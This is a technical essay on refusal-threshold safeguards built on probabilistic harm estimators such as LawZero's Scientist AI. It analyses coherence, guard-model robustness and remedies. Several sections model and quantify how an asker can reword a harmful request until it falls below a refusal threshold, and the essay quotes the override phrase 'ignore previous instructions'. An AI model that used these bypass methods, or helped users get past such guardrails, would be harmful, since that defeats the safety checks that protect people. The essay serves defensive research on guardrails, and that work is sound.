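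It does suggest a way for the Predictor to express doubt about its own calculation. Designers can ask the Predictor for the probability of the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 5%". The prior and the data determine whether that statement is true, so an ideal reasoner would answer 0% or 100%. A bounded Predictor might answer 90% because it hasn't done the full calculation. Like Garber's doubts about entailment, this 90% violates full coherence but is useful, since designers could withhold an answer unless the Predictor was, say, 99% sure of the statement. This only helps if the Predictor is good at judging how accurate its own estimates are.

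The accuracy guarantee also applies to a distribution of queries, not to each query. LawZero's researchers acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries. If the error bound fails on one in a million ordinary queries, a service that receives ten million a day would encounter about ten failures a day. But that rate doesn't apply to queries that someone has chosen because they fail. The proof assumes a fixed distribution, whereas an attacker studies the trained Predictor and changes the distribution in response. Because the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, the attacker can reuse a successful wording if nothing else in the system changes.

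### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

The safety case's central theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors combine to cause harm. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the refusal rule would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed total, compared with never answering. The theorem uses the posterior to measure this increase.

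The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, the score that training tries to reduce. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every stage of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C \times R.$$

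The bound holds because the share of dangerous Predictors within each band is at most $C \times R$, and the overall probability is a weighted average of these shares. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the overall probability would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate the two numbers directly, so the argument depends on reasons to think they are small.

$C$ should be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero says that training rewards only the explanatory power of the Predictor's hypotheses. Dangerous Predictors could therefore become more common only if they happened to share some feature that training favours for other reasons.

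The case for a small $R$ is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. LawZero's researchers imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each conversation. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns as safe. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$.

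They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. A neural network's errors are often related. If one false belief about psychology caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%. Coherence can make this worse, because a coherent Predictor extends a false belief to everything that follows from it. The researchers answer that widespread errors tend to raise the training loss and so move the Predictor into another band. This doesn't lower $R$ by itself, since $R$ is the largest share in any band. A more detailed version of the theorem weights each band by how likely training is to end up there, which makes their answer more persuasive.

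The argument does not extend to hostile questions. Harm requires a rare pattern of errors when there is no attacker, but an attacker may need only one error anywhere. Suppose there are a billion ways to word a harmful request, and the Predictor misjudges each with an independent chance of one in a million. About 1,000 wordings would then get through, and the chance that none would is about $10^{-434}$. If attackers could find these wordings, nearly every imperfect Predictor would be dangerous, so $R$ would be close to 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing.

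LawZero's researchers exclude hostile queries from the theorem's scope, though they give reasons to expect partial robustness. LawZero also says the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose restricting access to the system and using a second instance to screen out queries whose answers are likely to cause harm. If the two instances make the same mistakes, the second adds little protection.

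### Acceptable answers that add up to harm

Even with a perfect posterior, the refusal rule could allow serious harm, because it applies to one answer at a time. Suppose the rule limits the increase in the log-odds of harm from each answer to $\theta = 0.1$, the risk starts at 0.1%, and each answer raises the log-odds by just under 0.1. The system releases every answer, and if the increases add up, the risk reaches about 0.7% after 20 answers and 13% after 50. Taking the conversation so far into account doesn't prevent this, because each comparison then starts from the risk that earlier answers created.

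LawZero's researchers recognize this problem and separately assume that the refusal rule, applied with the exact posterior, keeps the total increase in risk over the period of use below the allowed amount. They say designers must check or assume this for each harm and each deployment.

One solution they mention is to divide a total risk budget among a limited number of answers. If the total allowed increase is 1 in log-odds and the system gives 50 answers, each may add 0.02. The risk in the example would then rise from 0.1% to no more than about 0.27%. At a starting risk of 0.1%, adding 0.02 in log-odds raises the probability by only 0.002 percentage points. The average arbitrage profit of GPT-OSS-120B corresponds to an error about 100 times larger than this. Designers could enforce such a budget only if the Predictor were far more accurate at low probabilities than that model was on stock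 returns.

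## Must incoherence always leave a way past a refusal threshold?

No useful estimator that anyone knows how to build is fully coherent, and current models often give different probabilities to two wordings of the same question. This suggests a general argument against any safeguard that relies on a refusal threshold:

1. A bounded estimator is incoherent somewhere.
2. Some of that incoherence puts equivalent requests on opposite sides of the threshold.
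3. An asker, meaning someone who wants a harmful answer and can choose how to word the request, can find such a pair at a bearable cost.
4. The version that the system accepts leads to the harm.

If all four claims held for every estimator, no threshold could stop a determined asker. The safest claim is that a bounded estimator is incoherent somewhere, since the known ways of avoiding incoherence are either very slow or useless for judging harm. The other three claims need more support.

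### From incoherence to a wrong decision

Incoherence does not always affect a decision. Suppose the refusal threshold is 10%, and an estimator puts the probability of harm at 40% for one wording of a request and 95% for another. A bettor could make a sure profit of 27.5 cents per euro staked, but the system refuses both wordings. Even a tiny gap changes the decision if it spans the threshold.

Rice's theorem, which is about computer programs, comes closer to showing that some equivalent requests must get different decisions. *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (Moyen, 2017) treats it as a statement about equivalent programs, meaning programs that compute the same function. If an algorithm always gives equivalent programs the same verdict, it must give every program the same verdict. An algorithm that accepts some programs and refuses others must therefore give some equivalent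 programs different verdicts.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a version that compares programs by the actions they perform, such as writing to a file. Suppose a system accepts a program that does nothing, refuses a program that erases a disk, and always gives equivalent programs the same verdict. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it without performing any action and then erases the disk. If the computation finishes, the program is equivalent to the disk eraser, so the system refuses it. If the computation never finishes, the program never acts, so the system accepts it. We could therefore use the verdict to determine whether any given computation finishes, but Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in general.

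The proof doesn't use probabilities, so it applies however good the estimator is and wherever the designers set the threshold. However, it requires programs of unlimited length. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists in principle, since it could be a finite table of verdicts. But no algorithm can produce the right table for every maximum length. Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that cause a recipient to act, but only for an idealized recipient who can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

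The result also depends on the kind of equivalence. *Godel's Incompleteness Phenomenon* (2012) notes that no analogue of Rice's theorem holds for logical theories with finitely many axioms. For example, a program could accept a list of axioms if they are all true in the imagined world that contains a single object, and refuse it otherwise. It would accept some lists and refuse others, but give logically equivalent lists the same verdict.

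A more important limit is that both programs in an equivalent pair may be harmless. Suppose a system accepts only programs from a short list that experts have verified as harmless. It often accepts one program and refuses an equivalent one, because it refuses every rewritten copy of a program on the list, but it never accepts a harmful program. Amer and colleagues prove that if no algorithm can decide which outputs a policy forbids, then every guard gives infinitely many wrong verdicts, but all of these can be refusals of permitted outputs.

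Such a guard doesn't have to refuse often. For any fixed pattern of ordinary use, we can choose a finite set of outputs that covers, say, 99.9% of it. A guard that allows the harmless members of this set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a harmless one at most 0.1% of the time. So incoherence doesn't always leave a way past a threshold. But building the guard requires knowing which members of the set are harmless, and Amer and colleagues show that no single algorithm can build these guards for every finite set.

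### What a margin can remove

A safety margin also shifts errors toward refusal. Suppose the true risk of a request, meaning the probability of harm under the exact Bayesian posterior, is 27%, and the estimator's log-odds are never off by more than 1. The estimate is then at least 12% for every wording, so a system with a 10% threshold always refuses.

To refuse every request with a true risk of 10% or more, the designers would need to lower the threshold to about 3.9%. Some equivalent requests would still fall on opposite sides of it, such as two wordings of a request with a true risk of 4%, but the designers were willing to answer that request anyway. If the margin is wider than the error, rewording can therefore get a request past the threshold only if the designers were already willing to answer it.

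*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) uses continuity to argue that some failures near a threshold are unavoidable. It considers a defence that rewrites prompts before a model receives them, leaving safe prompts unchanged and giving similar prompts similar rewrites. Prompts are treated as points in a space without gaps, each with a danger score that varies smoothly. Any path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one has a point where the score first reaches the threshold. The defence leaves every prompt before that point unchanged, and since its rewrites cannot jump, it must leave the prompt at that point unchanged too, so it fails to make that prompt safe.

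If the danger rises faster beyond that point than the rewriting can lower it, a region of prompts stays unsafe. However, Bhatt and colleagues say their theorems do not cover blocklists, output filters or classifiers that can reject a prompt. A refusal threshold is outside the theorem for the same reason, since switching from answering to refusing is a jump.

Sentences also change in discrete steps, so changing one word could move the estimate from 6% to 15% even if no sentence has an estimate in between. Bhatt and colleagues extend their results to discrete observations by drawing a continuous surface through them, but the points between the observations may not be prompts anyone can type.

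Even where the continuity argument works, it proves only that some requests score exactly at the threshold. If the estimator is accurate, these requests are about as risky as the designers were prepared to accept. Serious failures occur when the estimator greatly underestimates a request whose true risk is far above the threshold, and continuity alone does not imply that this ever happens.

### How an asker differs from a bettor

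A bettor who makes a Dutch book profits from a difference between the prices of two equivalent wordings. The bettor has to know that the wordings are equivalent, hold contracts on both, and come out ahead whatever happens. An asker needs only one estimate below the threshold, and doesn't need to know the estimate for any other wording or be able to prove that two wordings are equivalent. The asker also doesn't need a sure gain, because they may lose very little from a refusal.

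Let $q_1, \dots, q_n$ be the estimates for $n$ wordings of a request, and let $t$ be the refusal threshold. The largest sure profit per unit staked is half the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, while the asker needs only the lowest:

$$\text{bettor's profit} = \frac{\max_i q_i - \min_i q_i}{2}, \qquad \text{asker gets an answer if } \min_i q_i < t.$$

Raising the highest estimate from 40% to 90% increases the bettor's profit by 25 cents per euro but doesn't help the asker. If every estimate falls by 5 percentage points, the asker may now get an answer, but an auditor who measures only the arbitrage profit would miss the change because that profit stays the same.

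Unlike a bettor, an asker cannot raise the stakes to win more, but a single answer may be enough to cause great harm. The limit that logical induction places on traders' total winnings therefore offers little protection against an asker who needs to succeed only once.

### How long would a search take?

A simple model can show what determines how hard it is to find an accepted wording. Suppose a request has a true risk of 27% and the refusal threshold is 10%. In log-odds, these are −0.995 and −2.197. The estimate for each wording is the true log-odds plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two-thirds of the wordings get estimates between 18% and 38%.

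The chance that a particular wording gets an estimate below the threshold is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-2.197 + 0.995}{0.5}\right) \approx \Phi(-2.4) \approx 0.008,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. About one wording in 120 is accepted. An asker who tries wordings at random has an even chance of an answer after 86 attempts, although the estimator is right on average. Searching exploits the variation around that average. The lowest of 100 estimates is typically a little under 10%, whereas a typical single estimate is 27%.

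The result is very sensitive to the size of the errors. If their standard deviation is 0.3, only about one wording in 33,000 is accepted, and if it is 1, about one in nine. A standard deviation of 0.5 is not pessimistic for current models. Weng, Li and Martin found a standard deviation of at least 0.16 in probability across wordings of a classifier's question, which corresponds to at least 0.64 in log-odds because each percentage point of probability changes the log-odds by at least 0.04. But this is indirect evidence about what an asker would find, because designers control the classifier's question and an asker controls only the request.

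Lowering the threshold makes the search much longer. At 5%, about one wording in 21,000 is accepted, and at 3%, about one in 2.9 million. Each equal step down in log-odds cuts the acceptance rate by a larger factor than the last, because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster. This assumes that the most extreme errors, which are the hardest to observe, also follow a bell curve. If large errors are more common than that, lowering the threshold helps much less.

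The errors may also be correlated. An estimator that lacks the information that a chemical is toxic will probably underestimate the risk in every wording of a request about it. We can model this by splitting each error into a part shared by all wordings of the request and a part specific to each wording. If the shared part accounts for 80% of the variance, the errors of any two wordings have a correlation of 0.8. The table gives the chance that at least one wording is accepted, averaged over many requests with a true risk of 27%.

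| Wordings tried | 10% threshold, independent errors | 5% threshold, independent errors | 10% threshold, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.005% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.05% | 3% |
| 100 | 56% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5% | 15% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 38% | 23% |

Correlated errors don't change the chance that the first wording succeeds, but they make further attempts less useful. Most requests become very hard to get through, and a few become easy. If the shared error is zero, about one wording in 27 million is accepted. If it is two standard deviations below zero, about one in 12 is accepted.

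With a correlation of 1, every wording of a request gets the same estimate, so the estimator has perfect paraphrase consistency. Rewording then doesn't improve an asker's chance of an answer, but that chance is still 0.8% because the estimator can still misjudge the request itself.

Giving the same estimate for every wording of a request also doesn't protect against an asker who would be satisfied with any of several harmful answers. Suppose 100 different requests would serve the asker's purpose, each with a true risk of 27%, and the system's errors on them are independent. There is then a 56% chance that the system accepts at least one.

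### Is incoherence the real cause?

A harmful request gets through when the estimator underestimates its risk, although the argument at the start was that incoherence caused the failure. The next table shows four possible pairs of estimates for two wordings of a request with a true risk of 27%, again with a threshold of 10%.

| Estimates for the two wordings | Arbitrage profit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
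| 27% and 27% | 0 | refuses both |
| 5% and 5% | 0 | answers both |
| 15% and 60% | 0.225 | refuses both |
| 5% and 40% | 0.175 | answers one |

The estimator that gives 5% for both wordings is coherent but fails on both. The most incoherent of the four gives 15% and 60% and still refuses correctly.

An auditor who sees estimates of 5% and 40% for the same risk can tell, without knowing the true risk, that at least one is wrong. But both might be too high, in which case answering could be the right decision.

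In the search model, incoherence can make errors worse because each new wording of a request gives the asker another chance at a low estimate. If every wording got the same estimate, rewording would not help. Two estimators can therefore be equally accurate on typical wordings and still differ greatly in how easily a search finds an underestimate. So the argument should be about underestimates, with incoherence as one reason an asker might find them.

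### Does the accepted version still lead to harm?

Rewording a request can change what it asks for. A vaguer request may get a vaguer answer, which may carry less risk. If it does, a lower harm estimate is correct.

Suppose each rewording also changes the true log-odds by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the estimator's error has the same standard deviation. The system now accepts about one wording in 22. If a wording gets an estimate of exactly 10%, about half of the drop from 27%, measured in log-odds, comes from a real fall in risk and half from error, so its true risk is typically about 17%. Counting only accepted rewordings would therefore exaggerate how much danger gets through, but the accepted requests would still be much riskier than the estimator indicates.

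When the true risk is 27%, the apparent 73% chance that an accepted request causes no harm gives less protection than it suggests, because the probability covers everyone who might send the request. Suppose 30% of them intend harm, and 90% of those would succeed if they got an answer. The risk is 27% for an estimator that cannot tell the askers apart, but 90% for an asker who intends harm. Such people are also the most likely to keep searching after a refusal.

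Current chatbots sometimes accept a reworded request that is still harmful. Zhou and colleagues judged the responses to their reworded requests, so their count of harmful help excludes rewordings that had become harmless. But those chatbots had no separate harm estimator, so the results don't measure how a refusal threshold would perform.

An asker may not need a request above the refusal threshold, because several answers that are acceptable on their own can add up to serious harm.

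### Would a Scientist AI be harder to mislead?

Bengio and colleagues expect partial robustness against hostile queries mainly because of how the system represents text. Before training, a process called contextualization labels most text as a particular source's statement, and reserves plain factual statements for direct measurements, proofs and hypotheses about the world. A document that contains the sentence "ignore previous instructions" then becomes a record that its author wrote those words. The Predictor can treat this record as evidence about the author rather than as an instruction to follow.

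The same labelling should help if someone plants false claims in the training data. A planted claim that a poison is safe enters the data as a report that some source called it safe. The Predictor has to weigh the possibility that the claim is true against other explanations, such as that the source was mistaken or lying.

LawZero's researchers also expect the Predictor to account for ambiguity. Suppose a request has a 25% chance of having a dangerous meaning, which carries a 40% risk of harm, and a 75% chance of having an innocent one, which carries a 0.1% risk. The weighted average is just over 10%, so a system with a 10% threshold refuses. An asker therefore gains little from wording that merely makes an innocent meaning possible, as long as the Predictor assigns the dangerous meaning a reasonable probability.

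These are good reasons to expect protection from hidden instructions and from some false data. They apply much less to the search model, in which the asker gives no instructions and plants no data. Even if the Predictor treats a request as a record of what someone wrote, the words are still part of its input. If its errors depend on those words, some wordings can bring its estimate below the threshold.

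Contextualization may also be difficult to get right. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but do not provide a complete algorithm. Any system that carries it out has to interpret language, so it could make mistakes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments do not rule out attacks on this component or attacks that systematically change the training data. Their accuracy guarantee also does not cover queries that an asker chooses because the Predictor fails on them.

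Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) make a more general case against external safeguards in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones. They argue that this limits the use of a Scientist AI as a guardrail, since it will miss some dangers if it is less capable than the system it monitors. If it is equally capable, they ask why anyone would use the untrusted system.

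Developers may want an agent that carries out long tasks, and a Predictor with no goals of its own would not replace it. But Ball and colleagues are right that a safe design doesn't make the guardrail's task easy, because an honest Predictor can still miss a danger that is too hard for it to work out.

### Existence is easy to show, cost is not

A fixed, useful estimator will almost certainly accept some harmful version of a request with many possible wordings. If a request has 20 places where the writer could choose among five interchangeable words, it has $5^{20}$ wordings, or about 95 trillion. Even if the designers lowered the threshold to 1%, the model with independent errors predicts that the estimator would accept nearly 30 of them.

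The system would have many failures at that threshold, but only about one wording in 3.3 trillion gets through. Someone who tried a thousand random wordings every second would need about a century, on average, to find one.

Neither number is reliable as a prediction. Wordings that share 19 of their 20 choices will probably have similar errors, so 95 trillion wordings do not provide 95 trillion independent chances. The actual errors may also have a hard limit, and a wide enough margin would then reject every wording. But an asker who learns from earlier refusals could do far better than random search. The conclusion also requires the estimator to be useful and fixed, because one that refuses everything has no failures to find, and designers can correct a failure once they know about it.

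Tests can provide some of the missing information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate the most extreme results in a large deployment from a much smaller test. For each query in the test, researchers measure the probability that the model produces a certain unwanted behaviour. They then fit a trend to the ten highest probabilities, assuming that the logarithm of the largest probability follows a power law in the number of queries.

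For example, suppose the largest probability among 100 queries is about 6 in a million, and among 1,000 queries it is about 120 in a million. The logarithm of the probability has moved a quarter of the way towards zero. If each further tenfold increase in queries moves it a quarter of the remaining way, the largest probability among a million queries is about 2%. A test of 1,000 queries would not have shown a value that high.

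This kind of forecast assumes that the trend continues and that the test queries resemble those in use. Designers can use it to estimate what to expect from a million ordinary users, but someone deliberately searching for a way past the threshold draws queries from a different distribution. Measuring how well the system resists such a search requires testing it with people or programs that are trying to get past it, and recording how many attempts they need.

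Amer and colleagues give a simple formula for why this matters. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of uses come from an adversary, who succeeds with probability $\sigma$ and causes a loss of at least $\lambda$ each time. The expected loss per use is then at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda,$$

however accurate the guard is for everyone else. If one request in 10,000 comes from such a person, 5% of these requests succeed, and each success costs 10 million euros, the average loss is at least 50 euros per request. Theorems about coherence and computation cannot supply any of the three numbers. The probability of success depends on how the errors vary across wordings, how well an asker can search, and how much each attempt costs, so designers have to measure it on the system they intend to use.

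## Which remedies reduce the exposure, and what do they cost?

Suppose an estimator puts the probability of harm at 15% for one wording of a request and 1% for another, and the refusal threshold is 10%. The system refuses the first wording and answers the second, so an asker only has to find the second to get an answer. Designers can take the choice of wording away from the asker, combine the estimates for several wordings, or train the estimator to treat both wordings alike. All three take extra computation, and most also make the system refuse more harmless requests.

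### Restating the request first

A language model could rewrite every request in a standard form, and the estimator could then judge only that form. If two wordings of a request lead to the same standard form, they get the same estimate, and the asker gains nothing by switching between them. That estimate could still be 1%, and the system would then answer both.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, that suggests how much a perfect restatement could help. While Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B read a question that included such an opinion, the researchers overwrote its internal activations with those from the same question without the opinion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally.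 This method requires a clean version of each question, which the researchers already had. They consider it impractical to recover one for any harmful prompt that a user might write.

A rewriter may also leave out the detail that makes a request dangerous, or give two equivalent requests different standard forms. For computer programs, some mistakes are unavoidable because no algorithm can decide whether any two programs are equivalent. An algorithm that gave two programs the same standard form exactly when they did the same thing could decide this.

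Some requests are hard to read because their instructions are encrypted, and a rewriter would have to decode them before restating them. On *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, attacks of this kind reduced the guard model PolyGuard-8B's F1 score (which falls when a model misses harmful cases or flags harmless ones) to about 30% when it judged final responses.

Designers also have to decide how much context the standard form keeps. Leaving out who is asking may get a pharmacist refused when the full request would have been answered, but including it lets someone else imitate the pharmacist. The contextualization step in Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI involves similar choices about its training data.

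### Averages and maximums

A system can generate several rewordings of each request, estimate the harm of each one and combine the estimates, instead of relying on one standard form. The decision then depends on how the system combines the estimates.

| Rule for combining 15% and 1% | Combined estimate | Decision at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 8% | answers both |
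| Average the log-odds | 4% | answers both |
| Take the highest | 15% | refuses both |

Both averages make the estimates coherent. The first is the nearest coherent estimate in squared distance, and the second follows from the arbitrage formula, based on a logarithmic score, that Paleka and colleagues use. But if the 15% was right, averaging loses the one correct refusal and leads to two harmful answers. Using the highest estimate for both leads to two refusals, which is right if the 15% was correct and wrong if the 1% was.

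A system can also combine estimates for statements related in other ways, such as a claim and its negation. Asking about all the related statements in one query nearly eliminated the incoherence in Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts. Paleka and colleagues kept the questions separate. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, generates questions related to the one it has to answer, gets a forecast for each, and adjusts the forecasts to fit together. The adjusted forecasts obeyed the rules the program used, but they were no more consistent on other rules and no more accurate. Accuracy on paraphrases even fell when Dragonevskiy moved a small model's answers to the nearest coherent set.

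### More wordings, more wrongful refusals

Taking the highest estimate gives every wording a chance to trigger a refusal, including a mistaken one. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced guard models on *TRACE*, wrongly flagged 9.11% of harmless prompts and missed 9.58% of harmful ones. Suppose a system makes errors at these rates on any single wording. If its errors on different wordings were independent, the share of harmless requests it refused after checking $n$ wordings would be

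$$1 - (1 - 0.0911)^n.$$

Errors on different wordings of a request are probably correlated, so the table also shows results for normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.8 between any two wordings.

| Wordings checked | Harmless requests refused, independent errors | Harmless requests refused, correlation of 0.8 | Harmful requests answered, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9.6% |
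| 2 | 17% | 13% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 38% | 19% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 62% | 24% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 85% | 29% | 1.0% |

When errors are correlated, checking ten wordings instead of one reduces harmful answers to a sixth and multiplies wrongful refusals by 2.7. It also takes at least ten times as much computation.

Part of this benefit comes from being stricter. If the system checked one wording and lowered its threshold until it also refused 24% of harmless requests, it would answer 2.6% of harmful ones. If it averaged ten wordings at the same refusal rate, it would answer only 1.3%, slightly better than the 1.6% from taking the highest estimate. (This assumes that estimates for harmful and harmless requests are equally spread out.) So averaging fails in the example because the designers kept the 10% threshold, not because it is a bad rule.

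If an asker can influence which rewordings the system generates, they can lower the average estimate by writing a request whose rewordings mostly sound innocent. The highest estimate is harder to manipulate this way, because a single alarming rewording is enough to keep it above the threshold.

### Refusing on the upper end of an interval

An estimator can report a range, such as 1% to 15%, and the system can refuse if the upper end reaches the threshold. One way to get the upper end is to take the highest estimate over several wordings. The statistician Peter Walley developed a general theory of such intervals in 1991. In betting terms, the estimator buys a contract at the lower end of the interval and sells it at the upper end. Dragonevskiy restates Walley's main result, that a set of intervals avoids a sure loss exactly when at least one coherent set of probabilities fits inside them.

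Checking related statements against each other can also prevent a needless refusal. Suppose the estimator gives 1% to 3% for harm by route A with the stolen access code, 2% to 4% for route B, and 2% to 12% for either route. The thief can use only one of the routes, so the probability of harm by either is the sum of the two, which lies between 3% and 7%. With a refusal threshold of 8%, the system would refuse based on the original upper bound of 12%, but it can answer once it has lowered that bound to 7%.

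If the estimator had given 8% to 12% for either route, no coherent set would fit. A bettor could buy the contracts on the two routes for 3 and 4 euros, sell the contract on either route for 8 euros, and keep 1 euro whatever happened. Wide intervals can reflect honest uncertainty, but they are incoherent if no coherent set fits within them.

Intervals also solve a problem with the cautious oracle that Bengio and colleagues described in 2024. Its highest estimates for the access code are 4%, 5% and 6%, which are incoherent if an auditor treats them as ordinary probabilities. If the oracle also reports its lowest estimates, the intervals are 1% to 4%, 2% to 5% and exactly 6%. The auditor has no reason to object to these intervals, because the coherent set 4%, 2% and 6% fits inside them.

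Decision theorists have shown that this kind of caution can be consistent too. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a theorem of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler about people who judge each option by its worst expected result over a set of probability distributions. The earlier rewards were 0.92 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. With these rewards, the worst expected value of answering is 1 minus the upper end of the interval for the probability of harm, so someone who follows this rule prefers to refuse when the upper end is above 8%.

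The main drawback comes from wide intervals. An estimator that always reports 0% to 100% can never suffer a sure loss, but the system using it then refuses everything. If designers reward narrow intervals during training, the estimator may learn to overstate its certainty. Dragonevskiy conjectures that a second group of bettors, who profit when the intervals are too narrow for the recorded outcomes, would prevent this. He has not tested this conjecture, since all his experiments used single probabilities.

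### Auditing the statements around a request

Before releasing an answer, the system can also run the estimator on a small group of related statements and calculate the arbitrage profit. For the two wordings with estimates of 15% and 1%, the profit is 0.07. The calculation is a linear program, meaning it maximizes a weighted sum subject to linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. If the profit exceeds a chosen limit, the system could withhold the answer or ask a person to review it.

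Andrews points out that if the profit in this check is zero, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent. But the group of statements has to be small or have a simple structure, because the number of possible cases can double with each new statement.

The stock forecasts of GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model Andrews and Sarkar tested, give a rough idea of how often such an audit would interrupt a system. The arbitrage profit from its forecasts was at least 0.005 on 15 of 100 stock-days and at least 0.001 on 48. If the model were equally coherent about harm, an audit with a limit of 0.001 would withhold nearly half of all answers. A higher limit would withhold fewer answers, but it would miss most disagreements about rare harms, where the profit is always small.

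An alarm also doesn't show which estimate is wrong. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) counts how often guard models change their verdicts when someone adds retrieved documents to a request. This count doesn't require knowing the right answer, but, as the study notes, it treats a corrected mistake and a new mistake alike. The arbitrage profit has the same limitation, so an audit that leads to automatic refusals will block some harmless requests for which one estimate was too high.

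Audits are good at revealing faulty measurements. In Dragonevskiy's experiments, a formatting template took up the first word of a model's answer, the word he meant to read. In another format, the answers hardly correlated with those from the other formats, and an irrelevant introduction could reverse them. His filter for unusable answers missed both problems, but both produced large arbitrage profits between formats.

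### Training against a bettor

Designers can try to remove incoherence from the estimator itself. In *Position* (2026), a paper subtitled "It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency", Pres, Li and colleagues argue that developers should score groups of related answers together, because many faults are invisible in any single answer. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ measure how well a model with parameters $\theta$ does on its ordinary training task, and let $\phi$ be a score that is higher when its answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to related questions are more consistent. Training then maximizes

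$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\;y_1,\dots,y_n)\bigr],$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the questions and $\lambda$ sets the weight on consistency. Developers could also require consistency outright, or pull the model towards the nearest consistent set of answers. Pres and colleagues don't ask for perfect consistency. They warn that a model can avoid contradictions by becoming overly conservative, and that rigid consistency may hurt performance on tasks where context matters.

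Dragonevskiy's experiments show how this can go wrong. In the first, E-A1, he trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer factual questions and penalized it for the arbitrage profit a bettor could make from pairs of a statement and its negation, or from the same statement in two formats. On new statements, the median profit from negation pairs fell from 0.237 to 0.003.

However, two of the four runs produced uninformative models. Dragonevskiy describes two ways this can happen. A model can give every statement a probability of about 50%, or it can give extreme probabilities that agree with each other but not with the facts. A harm estimator that put every probability near 50% would refuse every request, and one that gave extreme but wrong probabilities might answer very dangerous requests.

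In the next experiment, E-A1b, he added an accuracy term, the squared error on statements whose truth he knew. He also saved the version of each model that had the best combination of accuracy and coherence during training. Eight of the ten main runs met his standard for stability, and another narrowly missed it. Average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, slightly above the 83.2% he got by training on the task alone.

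To separate the effects of the two terms, he later trained models with the accuracy term but without the bettor.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | Median profit, negations | Mean profit across two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Factual questions and accuracy term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Factual questions, accuracy term and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

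The accuracy term alone reduced the incoherence on negations by more than half, presumably because it trained each statement and its negation towards opposite values. It did not improve consistency between formats, where the whole improvement came from the bettor. Consistency between formats is more relevant to rewording, but the remaining profit of 0.041 still corresponds to an average gap of about 8 percentage points between the two formats. The same request could easily fall above a 10% threshold in one format and below it in the other.

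The method was less reliable on a larger model. With the same settings, one of four runs on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Dragonevskiy then tried two changes, giving the bettor less weight or the accuracy term more, with two runs each. All four runs were stable, but this is weak evidence that the problem is easy to fix because there were so few. Nobody has yet tested whether the method works on estimates of harm, or on the much larger models that companies now deploy.

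### Consistency training and harmless requests

Pinneri and Louizos trained the six guard models they had tested to ignore differences in wording. For each of a chatbot's responses, they generated paraphrases, calculated a single target from the guard model's own safety scores, and trained the model to give every paraphrase that target. They didn't need people to label the responses.

Using the average score as the target made the models change their verdicts less often, but it also shifted them towards calling everything safe and made them less accurate. Using the median lowered accuracy too. The preferred method chooses the target based on the shape of the scores on a log-odds scale. The target is the 25th percentile of the safety scores if a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the 75th if a few look much less safe, and the 40th if the scores are balanced. This method improved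 accuracy on a standard test for five of the six models, and all six gave more consistent verdicts.

This target is only slightly cautious. For the two wordings with harm estimates of 15% and 1%, it would be about 5%, so a system with a 10% threshold would learn to answer both.

Pinneri and Louizos also rewrote responses in styles that the models hadn't seen in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. The table shows the share of confidently safe responses that a model judged unsafe in at least one new style.

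| Guard model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1 billion | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 18.9% | 26.9% |
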